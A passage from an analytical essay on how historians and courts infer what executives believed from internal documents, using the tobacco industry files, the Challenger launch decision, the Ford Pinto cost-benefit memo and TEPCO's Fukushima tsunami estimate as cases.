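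*Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* shows the method in practice. Its first author searched for "Americans with Disabilities Act", then read the documents on either side of each useful one. She or he could find these because lawyers stamp a sequential number, called a Bates number, on every page they hand over. The author then searched for names and lawsuits that came up, and stopped when nothing new appeared, after retrieving about 5,300 documents. Reading the neighbouring pages is an easy precaution, since they may include the reply that rejected a memo's proposal.

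Snowball searching is good for reconstructing a project or a committee, but it can't measure how common a view was, because each step leads to more people who discussed the subject and misses those who never thought about it. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* narrowed more than 15,000 documents to about 416. For *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, broad searches for phrases such as "nicotine addiction" returned more than 40,000 results. Someone who read the top 350 would have seen a non-random sample of less than 1 per cent.

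The size of the archive also makes a striking quotation less informative. Suppose that one document in 100,000 contains an alarming sentence for some reason other than belief, such as a joke, an exaggeration or a summary of a critic's argument. An archive of 20 million documents would then contain 200 such documents. Finding one shows almost nothing about the company until a researcher knows who wrote it, who received it and what happened next.

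Quotations often reach readers without this context. A WHO (2017) chapter on the documents quotes a 1985 passage that includes the words "we can discredit our critics". It credits the passage to Philip Morris International but omits parts of it and names no author, so a reader can't tell whether a president was giving an order or a junior employee was drafting ideas. A Ford memo about car fires became notorious in a similar way.

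To learn how common a view was, a researcher would have to define a set of documents, such as every surviving memo from one research department between 1970 and 1975, and read a random sample. With 400 memos, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The sample would measure only what people wrote in the papers that survived, not what they thought, but it would show how often the view appeared in those papers, which a single quotation can't.

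### Seven chief executives under oath

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman that they did not believe nicotine was addictive (transcript in PBS's *Nicotine and Tobacco*). James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definitions of addiction because they did not intoxicate. William Campbell of Philip Morris offered what he called a common-sense definition, "I'm a smoker and I'm not a drug addict" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking was addictive five years later.

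The companies' files contain statements that appear to flatly contradict the 1994 testimony. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was in the business of selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". A 1991 Reynolds research report stated that "[w]e are basically in the nicotine business". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* sets the testimony beside papers like these, but the group campaigns against the industry and had good reason to choose the most damaging ones.

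Yeaman's memo is strong evidence of what he thought in 1963, but Thomas Sandefur testified for Brown & Williamson 31 years later, in 1994, and may never have read it. The Reynolds report is closer in time and came from Johnston's own company, but the quoted words do not mention addiction. An executive could say he was in the nicotine business without thinking his customers were addicts, as a coffee executive could about caffeine.

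Johnston's answer also depended on how he defined addiction. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General didn't change that classification until 1988. Johnston could have been sincerely using the older meaning, or he could have picked it because it let him say no. His answer is therefore weak evidence of whether he thought smokers could stop easily or knew that most could not. It would have been better to ask him what share of smokers who tried to quit he expected to fail, because that doesn't depend on the meaning of "addiction".

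Federal prosecutors investigated the industry but never charged the seven men with perjury. To convict any of them, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not believe his own answer. The government's civil lawsuit against the companies required less proof.

### How Kessler reasoned from files to executives

The government sued the companies in 1999 under RICO, a law against racketeering, accusing them of a decades-long fraud. Fraud requires specific intent, so the government had to show that people at the companies meant to deceive. Kessler heard the case without a jury. She later recalled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016) that the trial took nine months and that her opinion contained over 4,000 findings of fact.

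She occasionally had direct evidence of what an executive knew. In a televised interview in 1971 Joseph Cullman, president of Philip Morris, denied that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their infants. Two years earlier his own head of research, Helmut Wakeham, had given him information to the contrary. Mostly, though, Kessler reasoned from circumstances, in four steps that the appeals court set out and approved:

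1. Research inside the company pointed repeatedly to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive.
2. Memos over a long period showed people in the company accepting it.
3. The person who spoke in public was a chief executive, vice-president or head of research, whose job required familiarity with such research.
4. That person said the opposite in public.

She concluded that it was "absurd to believe" that such senior people had no idea that their statements were false.

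The third step is to infer from the company's files what an individual knew or believed, and this inference is much stronger for some people than for others. A head of research would almost certainly have known his laboratory's main results, but a chief executive who had come up through sales might have known only that the scientists were worried and the lawyers were handling it.

| Evidence | Example from the case | Whose belief it bears on |
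|---|---|---|
| A colleague informed the executive | Wakeham and Cullman, about pregnancy | Cullman's, on that subject, by 1971 |
| A witness recalled conversations | William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, said no executive he talked to had disputed that smoking causes disease | The executives he knew, as he remembered them later |
| Internal research and memos | The Reynolds report of 1991 | Its authors', and perhaps its readers' |
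| Rank | Heads of research making public denials | Whoever held the post, more or less strongly depending on the job |

Farone's testimony helps connect the documents to what people at Philip Morris believed. He worked there for 18 years, and Kessler found him credible. But he testified after the science had been settled and the industry disgraced, so he may have remembered more agreement than there was. He also argued that by hiring him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, the company implicitly admitted that existing cigarettes caused disease. The hiring suggests that managers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they were sure of it. A company might pay for a safer product even if it thought there was only a one in five chance that its main one was deadly.

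One document is more ambiguous than the appeals court acknowledged. William Kloepfer, head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote to its president that their position was "subject to the charge, and may be subject to a finding" that they were making false or misleading statements. The judges called this an admission, but read literally, it is a forecast of what critics and courts might say, and an honest but nervous publicist could have written it. It is better evidence that both men knew there was a problem than that either thought the statements were false.

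### Can a company know what none of its employees knows?

Suppose one employee knows that a chemical causes cancer, another knows that the product contains it, and a third, who knows neither fact, writes an advertisement calling the product safe. The company's employees together have all the relevant knowledge, but none of them has lied. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court in Boston upheld a bank's conviction under what is now called collective knowledge. Covington's *How DOJ is rethinking corporate crime prosecution tactics* (2026) describes the usual version of the doctrine, under which a corporation knows the sum of what its employees know.

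The tobacco companies appealed, arguing that Kessler had treated intent the same way, combining the knowledge of many people into a fraud that no individual had committed. The three judges of the D.C. Circuit were also "dubious" of collective intent. Although facts known across a company can be combined, they held that a court looking for an intent to deceive must examine the state of mind of the particular officers and employees who "made, ordered, or approved the statement".

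The appeals court still upheld the finding of fraud, because Kessler had also inferred individual executives' states of mind from the circumstances, which was permissible. The court accepted that such an inference could be valid even if the memos "may or may not have gone directly to the executive" who spoke. It also found that the executives had at least acted with reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

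Appeals judges have to accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so the 2009 decision gives historians little independent evidence of what Cullman or anyone else believed. Someone can also be reckless without holding any particular belief. An executive who deliberately avoided reading the research would meet the legal test for recklessness even if he privately believed the danger was probably exaggerated.

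A strong case about a group can leave doubt about its members. Suppose the evidence made it 90 per cent likely, for each of the seven men who testified in 1994, that he privately thought nicotine was addictive. If the seven judgements were independent, at least one of the men would be practically certain to have thought so, but the chance that all seven did would be only 48 per cent. Kessler could find a company liable without resolving every such doubt, but a biographer of one of the men would have to resolve the doubt about him.

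### The companies' defence

R.J. Reynolds (2010), in its request for Supreme Court review, again argued that nobody had alleged or found that any individual said something they believed to be false. Altria Group, the parent company of Philip Morris, asked in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a corporation could have intended fraud without evidence that any particular person in it had. The companies overstated their case, since the appeals court had cited Cullman's interview and Wakeham's information by name. But their description fits most of the findings, which concerned what people in certain jobs must have known.

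Reynolds also argued that its statements were opinions on continuing scientific disputes, or were true on at least one reasonable reading. This defence is most plausible for "addictive", which had no single agreed meaning, and for the 1950s, when Kessler herself found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on disease. It gets weaker with every later year. A Reynolds press release called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" 28 years after the company's own scientists had described the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes as "now well established". Both statements could be true if the doses were too small to cause disease, but anyone who knew of the scientists' finding would have had to believe something of that kind to make the press release's claim honestly.

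### Historians as paid witnesses

Both sides also hired historians to tell juries what people had known about smoking. Those who testified for the companies usually said that the public had heard for generations that cigarettes were dangerous, and that scientists had gone on debating the evidence. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian of science who testified for smokers, argued in a 2006 article that this combination suited the defence because the companies could blame smokers for ignoring a known danger and still deny having lied, since nobody had proof. He also accused the industry's historians of neglecting its internal papers.

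Historians who worked for the companies replied that they had accurately answered the questions they were asked, and that an unpopular client does not make testimony false. They could also fairly say that Proctor charged fees too, and that he was a campaigner whose book *Golden Holocaust* (2011) called for an end to cigarette manufacture. In 2009 company lawyers accused Proctor of harassing graduate students in Florida who had done research for a defence historian, which he denied. Reynolds also tried to subpoena the unfinished manuscript of his book.

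Fees are a reason to check a historian's work, but the lawyers' choice of question probably shaped the testimony more. A historian asked only about public awareness will go to newspapers and opinion polls, and can write an accurate report without opening a company file. A historian asked about deception will go straight to the files, and may find damaging sentences without checking how typical they were. In both cases lawyers serving a client set the limits, so readers of the testimony need to know what the witness was not asked.

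The defence historians' evidence also counts against their clients. If ordinary smokers had known for decades that cigarettes were dangerous, it is hard to see how company executives, who had their own laboratories, could not have known.

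## Challenger and the Ford Pinto memo, read in and out of context

A damaging sentence from the tobacco files could mislead anyone who had not read the papers around it. Similarly, scholars who later went back to the internal papers on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the fires in Ford's Pinto concluded that the public had misread the most famous evidence in both cases. That evidence was official vocabulary such as "waiver" and "acceptable risk" for Challenger, and a page of arithmetic comparing the cost of a car part with the value of a life for the Pinto.

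### Boisjoly's warning

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned about the rings six months earlier. Inspectors had taken apart a nozzle joint from an April 1985 flight and found the first ring worn away 0.171 inches deep and the backup ring 0.032 inches deep. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, engineers suspected that the first ring had never sealed. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the same thing could happen in a "field joint", which crews assemble at the launch site. If it did, he wrote, it would be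 a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

Boisjoly's "jump ball" described the odds of disaster if a field joint's first ring failed in this way. The phrase suggests about even odds, as in basketball, but he did not estimate how likely that failure was, so his memo gives no overall odds. The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs likewise depended on an uprising that might not happen.

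Boisjoly was also asking for staff, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound urgent. In his notebook entry for 15 August 1985, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, he wrote that an attempt to form a team to work on the seals had "virtually failed" on 19 July, and that his memo "finally got some response". But the memo is still strong evidence that he was afraid, because he was telling a superior something unwelcome, in writing, before anyone knew the outcome, and he argued against launching when the danger came up again in January.

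The memo is much weaker evidence about anyone else. Boisjoly's boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the presidential commission of inquiry on 25 February 1986. The transcript in Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) lists Lund and four other recipients, none of them at NASA. The managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center who oversaw the boosters probably never read it, but they knew about the damage because Thiokol had described it to them on 1 July.

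A second memo shows that worry about the shuttle's seals had reached NASA's headquarters. On 23 July 1985 Richard Cook, who worked on the shuttle's budget, wrote to his superior that flight safety "has been and is still being compromised" by possible seal failure. The memo leaked within two weeks of the accident, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that it conflicted dramatically with his superior's account of how much concern there had been. Cook's job was to estimate the programme's costs, and he was passing on engineers' fears second-hand, so his memo is poor evidence of how likely people at headquarters thought a failure was.

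In a 19 August briefing on the seals, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal in the field joints was the most critical concern, and that it was safe to keep flying if crews checked the joints for leaks. Quoting only one of these statements would misrepresent what Thiokol told NASA. The shuttle flew five more times between Boisjoly's memo and the Challenger accident, and Thiokol recommended launching each time.

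### The teleconference on the eve of the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida held a conference call about the weather. The forecast overnight low was 18 °F (−8 °C). Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers wanted no launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, in January 1985. After that launch, he had seen signs that a great deal of hot gas had blown past a seal.

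Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the line to talk among themselves, and a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined three other managers in approving the launch, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended going ahead.

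Nobody recorded the call, so historians know these remarks from what participants told investigators after seven people had died. Lund had read Boisjoly's memo, and he reversed his recommendation within about half an hour without new data. He may never have been as worried as Boisjoly, or he may have stayed worried and given in to his boss and his customer.

### One in 100 and one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA for estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only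 one.

Feynman's 1988 memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, describes how he collected some of these estimates. He asked three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager, Judson Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said success was 100 per cent certain "minus epsilon", and then that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

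These estimates concerned the shuttle's main engines, not the seals. Feynman also asked for them after the accident, when hindsight bias could have raised them. Nobody is known to have given odds for a launch on a freezing morning, which was the decision Lund and Mulloy faced. An engineer could have put the risk of an average flight at 1 in 100 and still thought this launch far more dangerous.

The managers' figure may not have reflected what anyone believed. A NASA safety analysis of February 1985 stated that the probability of success for a crewed shuttle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. He offered two explanations for the official optimism without choosing between them. NASA might have wanted to reassure the government and protect its funding, or the managers might have "sincerely believed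 it to be true", which would show that they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

The shuttle's record did little to settle who was right. It had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 79 per cent of the time, and if it were 1 in 100,000 they would be almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3 in favour of the lower risk, so a manager who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have become only 56 per cent confident in the lower one. But a manager who took 24 successes as proof could sincerely have become much more confident than that. Feynman objected that the O-rings' survival of earlier damage was no proof of safety, because they were not designed to erode.

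### Vaughan reads the papers in order

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied misconduct in organisations, expected Challenger to be a case of managers knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. She abandoned that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She read the commission's hearings, NASA's engineering papers and investigators' interviews, and did her own interviews. She followed the decisions about the joints forward from the 1970s to see what each document meant to people who did not know that Challenger would be lost.

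The waivers were a good test of her first explanation. After inspectors found the damage from April 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the problem, a formal bar to flying until somebody dealt with it. Mulloy then waived the constraint for flight after flight. Vaughan found that NASA's rules provided for waivers and required engineers to analyse the problem and give written reasons why the shuttle could still fly. Without knowing this, a reader could take the waivers as evidence of a manager repeatedly overriding a safety rule.

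"Acceptable risk" was also a formal category. Engineers could not remove every hazard from the shuttle, so each one that remained needed a written justification before a flight. NASA used the label "Criticality 1" for any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and hundreds of parts had it. Routine forms contained words that sounded to outsiders like an admission of recklessness.

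This changes how much a waiver should count as evidence. Suppose an outsider guesses that 50 per cent of managers who thought the joints dangerous would sign such a waiver, but only 5 per cent of those who thought them safe. The waiver then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and an outsider who was 50 per cent sure that a manager thought the joints dangerous should become 91 per cent sure. If both groups signed equally often, the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 50 per cent.

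Vaughan also found a pattern that repeated for years. The rings came back with unexpected damage, engineers treated it as a sign of danger and ran tests and calculations, and the group then formally accepted that amount of damage as safe. When worse damage appeared, the group compared it with the standard it had already relaxed. She called this the "normalization of deviance". She concluded that managers and engineers alike had come to believe the joints were safe enough, without anyone having to decide to gamble with the crew's lives. In her account, schedule pressure mattered because it shaped what people regarded as normal, not because it led them to break rules.

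She interpreted the teleconference in the same way. Marshall expected contractors to support recommendations with measurements, and Thiokol's measurements were inconclusive. Gas had got past seals on a launch at 75 °F (24 °C) as well as on the one at 53 °F (12 °C), and Thiokol had not asked for such a temperature limit before. To Marshall's managers, the engineers seemed to be making a weak argument for a new rule the night before a launch.

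### What the engineers objected to

Engineers on the call described a much less ordinary night. Boisjoly told the commission that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that this time NASA had made the engineers prove that it was not. If he was right, the managers were not simply following routine. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. He kept arguing with NASA's managers after his company had changed its position, and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

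Boisjoly and McDonald had reason to stress that others had overruled them, but resentful colleagues shunned Boisjoly for speaking out, and he lost his place at Thiokol. Their strongest support comes from Lund, who had voted to launch. He told the commission that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. His statement partly excuses his own vote, but it agrees with the account of the men he overruled. Vaughan's explanation was that Marshall always questioned contractors harshly and demanded numbers for any claim. Both accounts could be true, since managers who honestly believed the joints were safe would have asked for unusually strong proof that they were not.

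Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, made a different objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power, because managers had overruled engineers who told them not to launch. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone at NASA and Thiokol thought the joints were safe, because at least two people involved were frightened by that night.

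Vaughan's method is best at showing what words meant to the people who used them. It also shows that a manager could have signed every waiver in good faith, but it cannot show that Mulloy did. The purpose of most of these papers was to get flights approved, and a manager with private doubts would have filled in the same forms. A candid letter he wrote that week to someone outside NASA would be better evidence of what he believed than more waivers. His conduct is also some evidence. If he counted losing a shuttle as 1,000 times worse than a delay, launching made sense to him only if he thought that going ahead in the cold added less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. That suggests he did not share Boisjoly's fear, but this inference assumes that he weighed the odds at all.

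### The arithmetic of the Ford memo

The Ford Pinto, a small, cheap car that went on sale in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable. That analysis was a 1973 memo, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", which compared the harm that a safer fuel system would prevent with the cost of fitting it.

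| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

By the memo's figures, the change would have cost about 2.8 times the value of the harm it prevented. With the other figures fixed, the benefit would have equaled the cost if the memo had valued each death at about $689,000 instead of $200,000.

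Most readers took the memo to mean that Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of compensating its victims, and had chosen to let people die. If so, the memo would be strong evidence of what executives privately believed about risk, because it would show that they expected a specific number of deaths from a car they were selling.

### What the memo was written for

Some features of the calculation contradict that reading. The 12.5 million vehicles are 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, roughly what the whole American industry sold in a year, while only about two million Pintos were on the road in 1977. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the calculation's own heading, which refers to the "static rollover test", in which testers turn a vehicle over and measure how much fuel leaks out. Readers could therefore see from the heading that the memo was not about rear-end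 collisions.

The 1973 memo also came too late to be the reason for the design of the car in the best-known lawsuit. Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, was severely burned in May 1972 in a Pinto that Ford had built in October 1971, and the driver, Lilly Gray, died. The memo could still have influenced how long Ford waited before changing later models.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the memo's history in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leakage. It covered rollovers in American cars and light trucks in general, and it estimated costs to society, not what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits. Schwartz traced the $200,000 value of a life to NHTSA's figures. A Ford manager who wanted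 to remain anonymous later referred WardsAuto, a trade publication, to Schwartz's article to correct its account of the Pinto. Ford's interest in promoting Schwartz's version does not make it wrong.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, agrees that the memo dealt with rollovers and that Ford wrote it with a coming regulation in mind. But he says that Ford took the $200,000 from typical court awards for wrongful death. Schwartz's view that the figure came from NHTSA is more convincing, because the agency had published an estimate of $200,725 per traffic death in 1972. *Pinto Madness* reproduced the breakdown of that estimate, which included $173,300 for lost earnings. General Motors also used $200,000 per death in a 1973 calculation about fuel fires, which is easier to explain if both companies took the figure from the regulator. The two sources are easy to confuse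 because court awards also consist mainly of lost earnings.

Viscusi's main criticism holds whichever source Ford used. Lost income measures a family's financial loss, which is much less than the value of a life implied by what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Ford's low value of a life made safety improvements seem not worth their cost. But an engineer who used a regulator's number in a paper for that regulator did not necessarily think a life was worth $200,000.

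Like the tsunami estimate in the Fukushima case, the Ford memo was an estimate on file. To show that it reflected an executive's belief, a historian would need evidence that the executive had read it and relied on it in decisions about the Pinto.

### What Ford's managers knew about the Pinto

The better evidence of what Ford knew came out in Grimshaw's lawsuit. The California Court of Appeal's decision, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), describes crash tests that Ford ran while developing the Pinto. In one, a barrier moving at 21 miles per hour drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. In another test at that speed, a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier, the fuel pipe tore away and a bolt head pierced the tank. Cars with a rubber bladder in the tank, or with the tank above the axle, passed similar tests.

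Ford's vice-presidents probably knew these results. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of the crash tests, testified that top management went ahead knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that cheap repairs were possible. Copp had a quarrel with Ford. He said the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), he told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the Mother Jones story, so the article and his testimony are not independent evidence. But his successor, who had no such quarrel with Ford, also admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command.

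The most damaging document was an April 1971 report, exhibit 125 at the trial. It recommended that Ford delay fitting its cars with protective "flak suits" or bladders, which would have cost $4 to $8 per car, from 1974 until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Harold MacDonald, a vice-president who had approved the Pinto, chaired the meeting that discussed the report. The report is much better evidence than the 1973 memo because it covered the Pinto, dealt with the fuel tank and reached a named decision-maker before Grimshaw's car was built.

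The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal judges upheld the reduced award and found ample evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the danger. Like the judges in the tobacco appeal, they did not reweigh the evidence, so their opinion shows only that a jury could reasonably have reached this verdict. Ford also disputed whether bladders were practical at the time.

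Even exhibit 125 does not show how many people Ford's managers expected to die. A manager could know that a tank broke at 21 miles per hour and still think that few Pintos would be hit hard enough from behind, or that rival cars were no better. Later figures suggest that the second belief would have been partly right. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos on the road, against 7.3 for small cars generally. For fatal rear-end collisions with fire, though, an analysis of the years 1975 to 1980 gave the Pinto a rate of 2.74 against 2.24 for other small cars, about 22 per cent higher. The comparison is rough because the other small cars include the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine rather than its tank in the back, and because Ford had already improved some of the Pintos.

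Crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1973 gave similarly mixed results. A Pinto struck from behind at 38.5 miles per hour leaked more than a quart of fuel a minute, and the tank of a rival Chevrolet Vega also ruptured at 39.8. At lower speeds the Vega passed tests that the Pinto failed. Managers who compared the two cars could have known that the Pinto was worse in moderate collisions, but nobody could have worked out from these tests how many people would die.

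We can say with confidence that senior people at Ford knew about a specific weakness, knew of cheap ways to reduce it, and put off using them to save money. The claim that they calculated how many Pinto owners would burn, and found it cheaper to let them, goes beyond this evidence. Ford was acquitted of reckless homicide in Indiana in 1980 after three young women died in a Pinto, but the acquittal does not settle the matter, because the case was decided on the narrower issue of whether Ford had acted quickly enough to recall the car in 1978. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the prosecution that year, noted that the trial followed a steady flow of bad publicity.

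### When companies stop writing things down

A technical word also caused trouble for Ford in another case. A Georgia jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages after a teenager burned to death in a Ford Mustang II, and the appeal court quoted a Ford document that called a $2 million difference in cost "marginal". Viscusi points out that economists use the word to mean "additional", not "trivial". He may be right, but $2 million could also have seemed trivial to a company of Ford's size. Only the rest of the document could show which meaning the writer intended, just as Vaughan had to read NASA's procedures to find out what a waiver was.

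Jurors may treat a company's calculation as proof of guilt even when the calculation is sound. In a case against General Motors over a man who burned to death in a pickup truck, jurors who were interviewed kept saying of the company, "they knew". Engineers who estimate a danger do know about it, but so does any competent manufacturer, since no car is free of risk. A company that never made the estimate could look more innocent in court despite having taken less care.

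Viscusi thinks car companies learned to stop writing such analyses. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which the company had linked to 13 deaths. The 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety study of the switch. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and managers described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but knew that nobody would do it. Viscusi admits that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this, and he was arguing for legal protection for companies that analyse risks. But if he is right, a company's files may contain no sign of concern about a risk because employees feared that a jury would read what they wrote.

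## Fukushima and a tsunami estimate that executives did not act on

In the spring of 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received a written calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, its nuclear plant on Japan's north-eastern coast. The turbine buildings, which held emergency power equipment, stood on ground 10 metres above the local sea-level mark. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 15 metres high over the site. The water cut off the power needed to cool the reactors, and three of them melted down.

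Japanese courts then considered the calculation in two separate cases, a criminal trial of three former executives and a lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders.

### Where the figure came from

The calculation combined two publications from 2002. In February, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating how high a tsunami could rise at a nuclear plant, which did not treat the deep-sea trench off Fukushima as a source of tsunamis. In July, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term forecast that did. Its experts thought an earthquake like the one that caused the 1896 Sanriku tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, near Tokyo. They put the chance of one at about 20 per cent within 30 years.

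In 2006 regulators told operators to recheck their plants against new guidelines, which covered tsunamis that were very rare but reasonable to expect. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's decision in the criminal case (2025), TEPCO responded by hiring an affiliated engineering company. The company used the civil engineers' method to model the fault that caused the 1896 earthquake as if it lay off Fukushima, which the forecast allowed. The highest estimate was 15.707 metres, on the southern side of the site.

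The calculation estimated how high the water would be if that earthquake happened there, but not how likely the earthquake was. A manager could therefore accept the calculation and still doubt the forecast. Later accounts often treat the forecast and the calculation as one. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), for example, attributes the prediction of a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres to the 2002 forecast.

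The 2011 tsunami reached a height similar to the estimate, but it came from a different event than the one forecast. The forecast was about earthquakes with a tsunami magnitude of around 8.2, while the 2011 earthquake was much larger and began off the Oshika peninsula, 178 kilometres from the plant. Hindsight bias makes it tempting to treat the similar heights as a prediction that came true.

### Who saw it in 2008

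Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the tsunami estimate in June 2008. In July he put a plan for countermeasures on hold and asked for a study by an academic society, according to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020). In early August he told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, that the calculation had produced a high water level and that parts of the forecast were unclear. He said TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine it and would build protection according to the answer.

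So both men had seen the estimate. Tsunehisa Katsumata was TEPCO's president until June 2008 and then its chairman. The Supreme Court's decision, issued after his death, gives no date on which the estimate reached him.

Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the victims and the shareholders, argues in *After the Victims' Statements in the Fukushima Criminal Trial* (2019) that top management had already accepted the forecast. He claims that senior meetings in February and March 2008 approved using it in the safety recheck, and that the June meeting was supposed to settle how to protect the ground at 10 metres. If so, the executives found the forecast unreliable only after they saw the height it implied, which is the best argument that their doubts were not sincere.

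However, approving a policy at a meeting is weak evidence that everyone there believed the science behind it. Executives may use a forecast in a regulatory review because they expect the regulator to ask about it. In the criminal case, the Tokyo High Court similarly thought Muto could have seen a need to consider the forecast for the recheck without believing that such a tsunami was a realistic possibility.

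TEPCO had financial reasons to hope that the forecast was wrong. An earthquake in July 2007 had shut all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the company had made its first loss in 28 years. This financial pressure could have led an executive to hide his fears, or to believe sincerely that there was little to fear.

TEPCO did not report the calculation to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. This apparent concealment is weak evidence of what the executives thought of this particular danger, because TEPCO often withheld unwelcome information. It had admitted submitting false technical data at least 200 times between 1977 and 2002, and in 2007 it acknowledged that it had known for about four years about an active fault near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and had not reported it.

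### What a request for more study reveals

Kaido calls the request to the Society of Civil Engineers a way of buying time, but even someone who accepted the forecast might have thought there was time for a study. At a constant rate, a 20 per cent chance in 30 years of an earthquake anywhere along the trench is about 2 per cent for the two years and seven months between the end of July 2008 and the disaster. If a quarter of such earthquakes (an invented figure) happened close enough to flood the plant, the chance of a flood would be about 0.5 per cent during the study and about 5 per cent over 30 years. A manager could have tolerated the first risk but not the second, so asking for a study is weak evidence that Muto doubted the forecast.

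The lack of temporary protection is better evidence of what the executives believed. Johnson and colleagues list several steps short of a sea wall or a shutdown, such as moving the emergency power supplies uphill or putting them in watertight bunkers. TEPCO took no such steps. If an accident would cost 13 trillion yen, the sum a court later awarded, avoiding a 0.5 per cent chance of it was worth about 65 billion yen. The executives probably either gave the forecast much less weight than the forecasters did or never made this kind of calculation.

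### The engineers' word and the executives'

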